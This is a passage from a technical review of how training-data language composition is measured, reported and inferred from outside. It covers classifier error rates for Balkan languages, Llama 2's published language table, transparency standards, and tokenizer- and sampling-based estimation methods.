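The next table shows precision and recall, in percent, on two hard tests. One uses about 120 Twitter users from the Balkans, with each user's posts treated as one text. The other uses 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates. The last column shows the results of keeping a label only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both choose it.

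| Test and language | OpenLID-v2 | OpenLID-v3 | GlotLID | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Bosnian | 17 / 90 | 37 / 76 | 17 / 48 | 0 / 0 |
| Twitter, Croatian | 85 / 50 | 80 / 55 | 36 / 77 | 0 / 0 |
| Twitter, Serbian in Latin script | 0 / 0 | 100 / 31 | 82 / 24 | 0 / 0 |
| Parliament, Bosnian | 8 / 58 | 12 / 48 | 10 / 44 | 13 / 35 |
| Parliament, Croatian | 78 / 80 | 87 / 79 | 81 / 90 | 89 / 77 |
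| Parliament, Serbian in Latin script | 0 / 0 | 95 / 54 | 97 / 32 | 98 / 29 |

OpenLID-v3 can now identify Serbian in Latin script, and that label is almost always correct, but it misses about half of the Serbian sentences in the parliamentary test and more than two thirds of the Serbian users in the Twitter test. Its precision for Bosnian on Twitter roughly doubled but is still poor. The Bosnian figures are rough because the Twitter test has only 21 Bosnian users.

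Some of the remaining errors are not caused by the classifier. A native speaker read a sample of the mislabeled parliamentary sentences, and about a fifth contained nothing to show which of the three languages they were in. Roughly another fifth were long, colloquial sentences with irregular grammar, which the classifier often labeled "not a language". Filtering out text with that label therefore removes some informal speech, which English filters also tend to lose.

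Test sets have the same problem with closely related languages. A Norwegian speaker who relabeled the Nynorsk part of the FastSpell test found that 40% of the samples were also valid Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. lid.176's low F1 of 0.43 on Nynorsk in that test must be partly due to text that is valid in both forms.

Requiring both classifiers to agree gave the lowest false positive rate on every general benchmark, and the group used this method for HPLT 4.0. In the table below, FastSpell is the test closest to web text, and FLORES+ contains clean translated sentences.

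| Classifier | FastSpell: false positives | Precision | Recall | FLORES+: false positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v2 | 0.39% | 94.6 | 89.1 | 0.0089% | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| OpenLID-v3 | 0.25% | 95.7 | 89.6 | 0.0076% | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| GlotLID | 0.35% | 94.6 | 91.0 | 0.0038% | 99.5 | 98.1 |
| Both agree | 0.15% | 97.1 | 87.8 | 0.0026% | 98.3 | 96.5 |

OpenLID-v3 alone improves precision on the web sentences by about one point and lowers it slightly on the clean ones. Requiring both classifiers to agree helps more, and the gain is largest for rare languages. If a language accounts for one page in 100,000 and the false positive rates on FLORES+ apply to the crawl, about 11% of the pages in a corpus filtered with OpenLID-v3 alone would be correctly labeled, compared with about 27% if both classifiers must agree. Real pages are messier than FLORES+, so both figures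 are overestimates.

Requiring classifiers to agree reduces coverage because it excludes any label that only one of them has, which rules out most of GlotLID's languages. In a test on three regional languages of Italy, requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian samples. Overall recall was 69% with this requirement, compared with 74% for OpenLID-v3 and 75% for GlotLID.

In the Balkan Twitter test, the two classifiers didn't agree on any user, so the combined filter would have discarded all of the data. The group chose Twitter because its links and emoji make it more like the noisy web than their other Balkan tests. They hadn't yet run OpenLID-v3 on CommonLID, the web benchmark from Common Crawl, so it's unclear how much informal Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian this kind of filter removes from a crawl.

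## Llama 2's language table and what a reported percentage means

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in a model's training data. Meta did so in a table for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023, and reported that 89.70% of the data was English. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centered models handle other languages, treats this table as an exception to the usual lack of documentation. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) treats Meta's figures as the correct answers when testing a method for estimating a model's language mix from its output.

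Meta measured the mix with fastText's identifier and a threshold of 0.5.

| Label | Share |
|---|---|
| English | 89.70% |
| Unknown | 8.38% |
| German | 0.17% |
| French | 0.16% |
| Swedish | 0.15% |
| Chinese, Spanish, Russian | 0.13% each |
| Dutch | 0.12% |
| Italian | 0.11% |
| Japanese | 0.10% |
| Polish, Portuguese | 0.09% each |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% |
| Ukrainian | 0.07% |
| Korean | 0.06% |
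| Catalan, Serbian | 0.04% each |
| Indonesian, Czech, Finnish, Hungarian, Norwegian, Romanian | 0.03% each |
| Bulgarian, Danish | 0.02% each |
| Slovenian, Croatian | 0.01% each |

Meta left languages below 0.005% out of the table. The 26 listed languages other than English add up to only 1.91% of the data, so taking "90% English" to mean that a tenth is in other languages would overestimate the reported amount more than fivefold.

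### Documents and tokens

The table's percentages are shares of documents, so a one-paragraph page counts as much as a novel. Models train on tokens, and converting document shares into token counts requires an assumption about document length. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) estimates that Llama 2 saw 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.2 billion of Italian. These figures match the table's percentages multiplied by Llama 2's two trillion training tokens. That calculation is correct only if German and Italian documents have, on average, as many tokens as documents in the whole corpus.

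Swedish is a likely exception, because it ranks above Spanish in the table although Spanish is far more common online. *Apertus* (2025), the paper for an open Swiss model, reports 406 million Spanish documents in FineWeb2 and fewer than 58 million Swedish ones.

Wikipedia may explain the difference. LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, was trained partly on Wikipedia in 20 languages, which *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) lists, and all 20 appear in Llama 2's table. The Swedish Wikipedia is very large for its number of speakers because a program wrote many of its short articles. If Llama 2's data also included it, many of the Swedish documents would be stubs, and Swedish would make up well below 0.15% of the tokens. The other seven languages in the table, including Chinese and Japanese, would have to come from other sources or from additional Wikipedias. This is a guess because Meta didn't disclose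 Llama 2's sources.

### What "unknown" hides

fastText always gives some label, so "unknown" presumably means that no language scored at least 0.5. This group is more than four times the size of all the listed non-English languages together. Meta attributes part of it to programming code but doesn't give the amount. The rest could include pages split about evenly between two languages, garbled text, lists of names, informal English and text in languages that the identifier doesn't cover.

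Even if fastText made no mistakes above the threshold, the non-English share could therefore be anywhere from 1.91%, if the unknown documents contained no foreign text, to 10.29%, if they were all in other languages. The true share is probably much closer to the lower figure, since Meta confirms that some of the unknown documents are code, but the table doesn't provide enough information to narrow the range.

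The English share depends on the denominator in the same way. English makes up about 90% of the corpus with the unknown documents included and 97.9% without them, with other languages making up the remaining 2.1%. A developer could accurately report either figure.

The English row may also contain some code. Most programming languages use English keywords, and many programmers write comments in English, so some code files probably score above 0.5 for English.

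### Correcting a reported share

Even the 1.91% is a count of labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Let $x$ be the true share of non-English documents and $q$ the reported share. Let $r$ be the recall, here the share of non-English documents that get a non-English label above the threshold, and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of all other documents that get one by mistake. The reported share is then the sum of the correct and the mistaken labels:

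$$q = r\,x + f\,(1-x) = f + (r-f)\,x .$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$x = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a developer reports that 2% of a corpus isn't English. The table shows the true non-English share for several false positive rates, at a recall of 0.9 or 0.8.

| False positive rate | True share, recall 0.9 | True share, recall 0.8 |
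|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Recall has little effect on the estimate. The false positive rate matters far more, because it applies to the roughly 98% of documents that aren't in another language. Each percentage point added to that rate lowers the estimate by about 1.1 points. If the rate is above 2%, the formula gives a negative share, which would mean the rate was measured on text unlike the corpus.

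The rates in this example may be too high for ordinary English web pages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer's check of C4 implies a false positive rate below 0.01%. At that rate, a reported 2% would be nearly correct. But C4 had already passed a strict English filter, which probably removed much of the English text that identifiers misclassify.

Llama 2's data also contains code, which fastText may classify much less accurately. If code made up 8% of the documents and a tenth of it got a non-English label above the threshold, the false positive rate would be about 0.8%. A reported 2% would then mean a true share of about 1.3%. Meta published neither the recall nor the false positive rate, so outsiders cannot correct the real table.

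### Why the small shares are unreliable

One wrong label per thousand documents is enough to account for the entire reported share of a language listed at 0.1%. Kargaran and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 0.14% per language for lid.176 with the same threshold. At that rate, the formula would reduce Swedish's reported 0.15% to about 0.01%.

The table shows that the average false positive rate must have been much lower here. If Meta used lid.176, about 150 of its labels each covered less than 0.005% of the documents, so each of those labels must also have had a false positive rate below about 0.005%.

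But errors don't spread evenly over the labels, because lid.176 seldom assigns labels for small languages. It probably mislabels English text and code mostly as large languages like the ones in the table. The order of the rows is especially uncertain, since French and Swedish differ by only 0.01 percentage points, or one document in 10,000.

Researchers have nevertheless used the table to decide which languages were scarce in Llama 2's training data. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) classes Arabic and Hebrew as extremely low-resource because they are missing from the table. Kew and colleagues more cautiously describe the amounts of Greek, Hindi and Icelandic data as unknown but probably small.

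A language missing from the table could still have had a lot of text in the training data. If its documents were of average length, a 0.005% share would be 100 million of the two trillion tokens. That is 40 times the amount of French that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found in OpenWebText. Any of the missing language's documents in the "unknown" group would add to that.

### Auditing a corpus with its own filter

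The correction fails completely if the developer has already filtered the corpus with the same classifier. Suppose a pipeline keeps only the pages that fastText scores at 0.5 or higher for English, and the developer then runs the same model on the result with the same threshold. Every page gets an English label again, including the foreign pages that fastText misclassified the first time.

On such text, $r$, $f$ and the reported share are all zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the audit provides no information about the true share. It would report 100% English whether the corpus contained 0.1% Nigerian Pidgin or 5%.

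A developer's statement about an English corpus can be circular in this way even when it involves no calculation. In the Hugging Face discussion *about language distribution*, Leon-Leee asked the makers of an open corpus for statistics on its languages. They replied that the Common Crawl part contained only English documents and gave the filter setting, a fastText score of at least 0.65 for English. The setting shows how they selected the pages but not how many of them are in English.

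This problem may affect Llama 2's table too. For the original LLaMA, Meta reported a language filter only for the Common Crawl data. If it filtered Llama 2's web pages the same way, those pages would add almost nothing to the non-English rows, however much non-English text they contained. Most of the 1.91% would then come from unfiltered sources such as Wikipedia, which would fit the list of languages. Meta disclosed too little about Llama 2 to settle this. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of what developers disclose about training, gave Llama 2 no credit on any of the audit's three criteria for data processing.

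Classifying individual lines instead of whole documents solves part of the problem, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer's check of OpenWebText showed. But this still misses lines that fastText mistakes for English even when classified separately. Finding those lines takes a different kind of classifier or a human reader.

### What other developers published

OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from GPT-2's data, but it kept some for GPT-3 and published language statistics on GitHub. Kew and colleagues summarize them as about 93% of documents in English and 7% in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of how safely models respond in different languages, reports 92.65% English, 1.82% French and 1.47% German without stating the unit. Neither work names the classifier that produced the figures.

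At face value, French made up more than eleven times as large a share of GPT-3's training data as of Llama 2's. GPT-3 would also have been trained on more French in total, about 5.5 billion tokens against 3.2 billion, although its training data was less than a sixth of the size. The comparison is shaky because the two companies may have counted different units and treated unidentified text differently. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to come from measurement differences alone, so two models that are both "about 90% English" can have very different amounts of French in their training data.

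*All Languages Matter* also lists PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, at 70.00% English, marked as a rough estimate. The researchers assumed 30% of its data was non-English because PaLM's was 22% non-English and Google had described PaLM 2's as more multilingual. Without that explanation, the two decimal places make the estimate look as precise as the measured figures next to it.

Meta's disclosures changed with each generation of Llama:

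- **LLaMA (2023):** Islam and Zaman record a full list of sources with their shares, including 67% Common Crawl and 4.5% Wikipedia, but there was no breakdown by language. Wikipedia's 19 languages other than English can't have supplied more than 4.5% of the data.
- **Llama 2 (2023):** Meta published the language table but no list of sources.
- **Llama 3.1 (2024):** Meta described a fastText pipeline covering 176 languages, and a training mix of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It gave no shares for individual languages.
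- **Llama 4 (2025):** Meta released no technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

The 8% for Llama 3.1 is the share of a category that Meta put into the mix on purpose, so it excludes any non-English text that leaked into the other three categories. It also includes any English that the pipeline mislabeled as another language. For these reasons, it isn't comparable with Llama 2's 1.91%.

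### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave the language composition of the training data an indicator of its own. Islam and Zaman reprint the full criterion. To earn the point, a developer must:

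- report every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, with its share of documents to two significant figures
- describe briefly how it labeled the languages, with a link if the tool is public

The developer may add an "unknown" category.

Llama 2's table easily meets the criterion. English is the only language above 1%, so Meta could have earned the point by reporting "90% English, 8.4% unknown" and linking to fastText. The criterion doesn't mention a threshold or an error rate, or limit the size of the unknown group. An audit that used the same classifier as the filter would also pass.

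Few developers meet even this standard. In 2025, the 13 companies in the Index scored an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 for the companies scored in 2024. Wan and colleagues found them least open about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports poor scores in the group of indicators that includes language composition. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

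Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the indicators to 41 model releases from 17 families, with a cutoff of late August 2026. Thirty-seven releases got credit for disclosing the size of their data, but only Llama 2 and the first generation of Falcon, a model family from Abu Dhabi, got credit for disclosing its language composition. The next release they examined in each of those two families did not. ChatGPT drafted the scores and both researchers checked them, but the second worked from the first one's records, so they may have missed some disclosures.

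None of the 14 most open releases, whose developers share training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it, earned the point either. The omission matters less for these releases because outsiders can often run their own language identifier on the text. For a closed corpus, the developer's figure is usually the only direct measurement.

### The EU's template

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. On July 24, 2025, the European Commission released the form they must fill in, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

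The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* has one field for the languages of the training data as a whole, where providers are meant to describe the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones. They don't have to give each language's share, name a classifier, or report a threshold or an error rate. The section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content but not data selection, so a language filter has no obvious place in it. Providers can report even the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

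Under these rules, a provider with Llama 2's data could truthfully claim to cover 17 of the EU's 24 official languages. The 16 other than English together make up 1.2% of the documents. Croatian, at 0.01%, would appear in the same list as English.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and that the EU's AI Office was due to begin enforcing it on August 2, 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

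When Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026, they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They cite a report by the news site Euractiv in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements. They found four summaries from smaller organizations and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that didn't mention the Act. They graded all five on up to 242 questions.

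| Model | Provider | Transparency score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) |

Five of the questions concern the language field. They cover whether the provider names the languages instead of just giving their number, whether it mentions the EU languages, and whether the information is accurate. None is about language shares. An outsider can't easily judge accuracy without the data, and a list of languages produced by a classifier will include any language the classifier found by mistake.

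Apertus did well under one scheme and badly under the other, getting the highest grade for its EU summary but no credit from Islam and Zaman for language composition. The Apertus paper gives document shares for the 40 largest languages in FineWeb2, one of the model's sources, starting with Russian at 13.26%. But the developers then kept only 10% or 33% of the documents in each of the 20 high-resource languages, so the published shares differ from the model's training mix.

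## Estimating a model's language mix from outside

Outsiders can't run a classifier over a closed model's training data, but they can often look for evidence of its language mix in the model's tokenizer and in the text it generates. Many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can work out what a query will cost.

### How merge order reflects the training text

Most language models use a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer. To train one, a program splits text into words and the words into bytes, which in English are single letters. It then counts all adjacent pairs and merges the most frequent one into a new token wherever it occurs. The program repeats this tens or hundreds of thousands of times. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The finished tokenizer lists the merges in the order they happened.

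That order depends on the mix of languages in the text. As an invented example, suppose that every 1,000 pairs of letters include these numbers of three pairs:

| Pair | English text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 1 |
| es | 13 | 30 |
| in | 22 | 12 |

A tokenizer trained on an unknown mix of the two merged "th" first and "es" second. Let $a$ be the English share. Since "th" beat "es",

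$$30a + 1(1-a) \ge 13a + 30(1-a),$$

so $a$ is at least 0.63. Since "es" then beat "in",

$$13a + 30(1-a) \ge 22a + 12(1-a),$$

so $a$ is at most 0.67. Two merges are enough to place the English share between 63% and 67%.

In *Data Mixture Inference*, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI applies this reasoning to real tokenizers. For each language $i$ they take a sample of text, apply the tokenizer's merges one at a time and count the pairs that remain. If $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ is the count of pair $p$ just before merge $t$, and $m^{(t)}$ is the pair that the tokenizer merged at that point, the shares $\alpha_i$ must satisfy

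$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \ \ge\ \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

The samples differ from the developer's text, so no set of shares satisfies every inequality exactly. The team therefore uses a linear program, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount. They use up to the first 30,000 merges, and solving the program for a commercial tokenizer can take a day.

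### Accuracy on known mixtures

The team trained 100 tokenizers for each test on random mixtures with known shares. They published the errors as logarithms, and the table shows them converted to typical errors in percentage points.

| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 languages | 0.015 points |
| 112 languages | 0.014 points |
| 10 languages, tokenizer that starts from characters instead of bytes | 0.9 points |
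| 10 languages, web text in the tokenizer but Wikipedia as the sample | 1.7 points |

Random guessing gives an error of about 12 points with 10 languages. The first two results are extremely accurate, but the tokenizers and the samples came from the same web corpus, OSCAR. Nobody outside a company has a sample that matches its data this well, so the Wikipedia test is a better guide to a real audit, although the team considers its mismatch extreme.

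In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found larger errors when they tested the method on equal parts of English, French, Chinese and Japanese. The method overestimated English and French and underestimated the other two, with an average error of 9% of each share, or about 2 percentage points on a share of 25%.

Their own method uses each token's position in the vocabulary, since BPE creates common tokens early. They found that the relation between position and frequency has a similar shape in very different corpora, so they fit it on known text and use it to estimate how often each token occurred in the hidden text. They then divide each token's frequency among the languages in proportion to how often the token appears in known text in each language. This cut the error to about 3%. They tested only equal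 mixes of languages, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a corpus that is 99% English.

### What the released tokenizers contain

The next table shows the estimates in *Data Mixture Inference* for ten released tokenizers. Llama 3 reuses the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adds 27,744, so its row covers only the added ones.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
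| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA | 49.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3, added merges | 21.3% | 30.2% | 48.5% |
| Mistral | 57.6% | 25.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral NeMo | 35.0% | 18.3% | 46.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 82.0% | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude (versions 1 and 2) | 38.8% | 57.5% | 3.7% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 25.9% | 28.4% |

These are shares of bytes. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Hindi letter takes three, so languages in those scripts get a larger share than they would in a count of characters. The shares also depend on whether code is included. Without code, 58% of GPT-4o's tokenizer training data is in languages other than English.

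The GPT-2 row is the nearest thing to an outside check of an "English only" claim, and it supports OpenAI's statement that it removed other languages. It can't be used to measure how much slipped through, because OpenAI's own count of French in GPT-2's data was 0.025%, far below the errors in the table of tests. The 0.2% for other languages consists of 0.1% Japanese and 0.1% Lojban, which hardly anyone writes. The estimate for GPT-4o is also 0.2% Lojban, as much as Icelandic, so some of the 68 languages found to make up at least 0.1% each of its data may be noise.

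The method also depends on language identification, because OSCAR's developers sorted its pages with fastText. The estimate for Croatian is 0.0% for all ten tokenizers, although LLaMA's training data included the Croatian Wikipedia. OSCAR had 26.5 megabytes labeled Croatian, compared with 7.7 gigabytes labeled Serbian, so confusion between the two languages is a plausible cause.

Errors in the English sample matter most for an English-only claim. The team's English web text came from Common Crawl and had already passed an English filter. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of this sample is really French, and that the developer's corpus contains a share $x$ of French. The program will then attribute to French only

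$$\frac{x-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the developer's filter lets through as much French as the filter used to build the sample, the estimate of French is zero. The tokenizer can reveal French beyond the usual leakage, but it can't be used to measure the leakage itself.

### A tokenizer's data may not be the model's data

A developer can train the tokenizer on one mix of text and the model on another. Meta reported that LLaMA's training data was 82% web text and 4.5% books, but its tokenizer's training data was an estimated 11.3% web text and 23.1% books. The team suspects that Meta chose more books for the tokenizer because their vocabulary is more standard than the web's. Meta reused this tokenizer for Llama 2, whose language table lists 1.91% for other languages, compared with an estimated 31.7% in the tokenizer's data. The method is less accurate for LLaMA's character-based tokenizer,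 but an error of about one percentage point can't explain a 30-point difference.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless gives LLaMA's pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. Both can be true if Meta drew on the same sources in different proportions. GPT-NeoX's developers, for example, gave some parts of their corpus extra weight when they trained the tokenizer.

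A tokenizer is even weaker evidence of a model's language mix when it was made for a different model. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained almost entirely on English, although OpenAI kept some text in other languages in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the training data of two open-weight models as "mostly English", but their tokenizer is an extended version of GPT-4o's, whose training data was an estimated 39% other languages. Because OpenAI made that tokenizer for a different model, the estimate neither supports nor contradicts the claim about gpt-oss.

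Some of GPT-4o's tokens also suggest that the models using its tokenizer saw little of the text that shaped it. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that more than 40% of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens refer to pornography or online gambling. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* tested whether GPT-5 and gpt-oss models could translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens. All five models failed on about a fifth of the tokens in every attempt, so those strings were probably rare or absent in the models' training data.

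The estimates for Chinese are also hard to reconcile. *Data Mixture Inference* puts Chinese at 0.8% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution* uses token positions to estimate that about 0.5% of the pages in GPT-4o's training data relate to a single pornographic phrase. If both figures refer to the whole corpus, pages related to that phrase would make up more than half of the Chinese text, which is hard to believe even allowing for the difference between pages and bytes.

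### Sampling the model

Sampling text from the model itself avoids the tokenizer problem. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, two researchers at the Japanese company CyberAgent generated 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from each model, prompting it with only the beginning-of-text token. They labeled each sequence with fastText and used the language shares to estimate the training mix.

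To test this, they ranked the languages in Llama 2's output and compared the ranking with Meta's published table using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of languages and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 13-billion one. Ignoring ties, 0.80 means that about nine pairs in ten were in the same order. In a separate check of the larger model with two random seeds, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.71. The researchers take these as a sign of stability, but they are noticeably lower than 0.80. Versions of Llama 2 further trained as assistants scored 0.62 and 0.60, so the method suits base models better than the chatbots most people use.

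A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the shares are the right size. If every language other than English appeared three times as often in the output as in the training data, the ranking would be unchanged. The estimates below are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest. They come from base models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025.

| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | Russian | Other |
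|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (for comparison) | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 9.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

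For Llama 3.1, the languages other than English add up to 7.7%, close to the 8% Meta reported for multilingual text in its training mix. This agreement may be partly luck, since fastText had to give code some language label and Meta counted code separately. The merges Meta added to the tokenizer would have been a very poor guide, at 48.5%.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to these estimates. A language with a true share of 0.1% would appear in about 100 of the 100,000 sequences, give or take 20. The larger uncertainty is whether the mix of languages in a model's output matches the mix in its training data. The researchers also had the models keep generating past the end of a text, so one sequence can contain several texts in different languages and still get a single label.

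### One classifier checking another

Meta used fastText to produce its table, and the CyberAgent researchers used it to classify the model's output, so comparing the two can't detect fastText's mistakes. If a model reproduces its training mix perfectly, fastText will make the same errors on both, and the two figures will match however wrong they are. Agreement is evidence that the model writes in roughly the proportions it learned from, but not that 90% of the data was English.

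The same problem affects a test that looks more independent. The researchers compared the output of OLMo-1B with 100,000 documents from Dolma, the English-filtered corpus it was trained on, and found a correlation of 0.71. The non-English text in Dolma is mostly leakage, and traces of it seem to reappear in the output. But the researchers labeled both the corpus and the output with fastText. If fastText mislabels lists of product names as Latin, it will do so in both, and the rankings will agree on Latin even if neither contains any.

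Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct for such errors. They run their classifier on reference text with known labels and record how often it mistakes each category for each other one. These rates form a table $C$, called a confusion matrix. If $\pi$ is the true mix of the generated text, the classifier's average output should be

$$\bar{p} = C^{\top}\pi,$$

and they search for the mix $\pi$ that comes closest to producing the observed $\bar{p}$. With only two categories, English and everything else, this is the same correction that applies to a developer's reported percentage.

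They tested it on mixes of text types, such as web pages, code and books, and on mixes of programming languages, but not on human languages. Their score is the overlap between the estimated and the published mix. It was 94.5% for OLMo-1B and 95.1% for LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model. Without the correction the scores were already 92.8% and 93.4%, so most of the accuracy came from a good classifier. The score also tends to be high when one category dominates the corpus. Since 81.1% of OLMo-1B's data was web text, an estimate of "all web" would have scored 81.1%.

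The estimates were poor for small categories. For OLMo-3, a later model, the estimated share of Wikipedia was 8.3%, but the true share was 0.04%. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mixed toxic text into the training data of small models, and the estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7% for true shares of 5%, 10% and 20%. The estimates rose with the true share but were 2 to 3 points too high. An error of that size would hide the few tenths of a percent of non-English text that typically get past an English filter.

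The overlap also depends on the prompt. It fell from 94.5% to 22.7% when Luo and colleagues asked OLMo-1B for explanatory writing instead of using neutral prompts. An auditor could similarly distort an estimate of a model's language mix, for example by writing the prompts in English.

### Testing for single documents

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by measuring whether the model predicts it unusually well. Adding up the results of many such tests gives a poor estimate of a training mix. Luo and colleagues tried eleven of these methods on four general-purpose models, and the estimates overlapped with the published mix by 23% to 48%, compared with 79% to 95% for their own method. *Data Mixture Inference* cites a survey in which many membership tests did barely better than chance on deduplicated training data.

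One confirmed French document refutes a literal claim of "English only", whatever the foreign share. Fluent French in a model's output is also strong evidence against the claim, since a model can't learn French vocabulary from English alone. But even GPT-2's filtered data contained some French, so refuting the literal claim isn't very useful. It is more useful to know whether the foreign share is 0.1% or 2%, and failing to find any French document isn't enough to determine that.

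### Audits with access to the data

With access to the corpus, an auditor can measure the share directly by combining a classifier with human readers. Suppose that fastText flags 0.3% of the lines as foreign, and that readers find 95% of a sample of those flags correct. That accounts for 0.285% of the corpus. The readers then check 3,000 random lines from the 99.7% that fastText labeled English and find three foreign ones, or 0.1%. The estimate for the whole corpus is

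$$0.003 \times 0.95 + 0.997 \times 0.001 \approx 0.38\%.$$

With only three such lines, the 95% range is about 0.3% to 0.6%. That range is wide, but the estimate includes the foreign text that the classifier missed, which can't be isolated using the tokenizer or the generated text. Reading the 3,000 lines would take about an hour at the speed that Kreutzer and colleagues measured for English. Pages in Nigerian Pidgin or Scots would need readers who know those languages, and agreement on what counts as English.

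Companies are unlikely to share a whole corpus, and an outsider would also need to know that it was the one used to train the model. Two proposals address these obstacles. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a given set of weights. The developer commits to the random seed before training. Because a model temporarily overfits recent examples, the verifier can also check whether it trained on them. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows how a developer can use cryptography to prove how its training data is distributed without revealing the data.

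Neither proposal removes the need for correct labels. A developer could prove cryptographically that fastText classified 99% of its pages as English, but some of those pages may still be in Pidgin. A stronger proof would show that a few thousand lines were chosen at random and how human readers labeled them.
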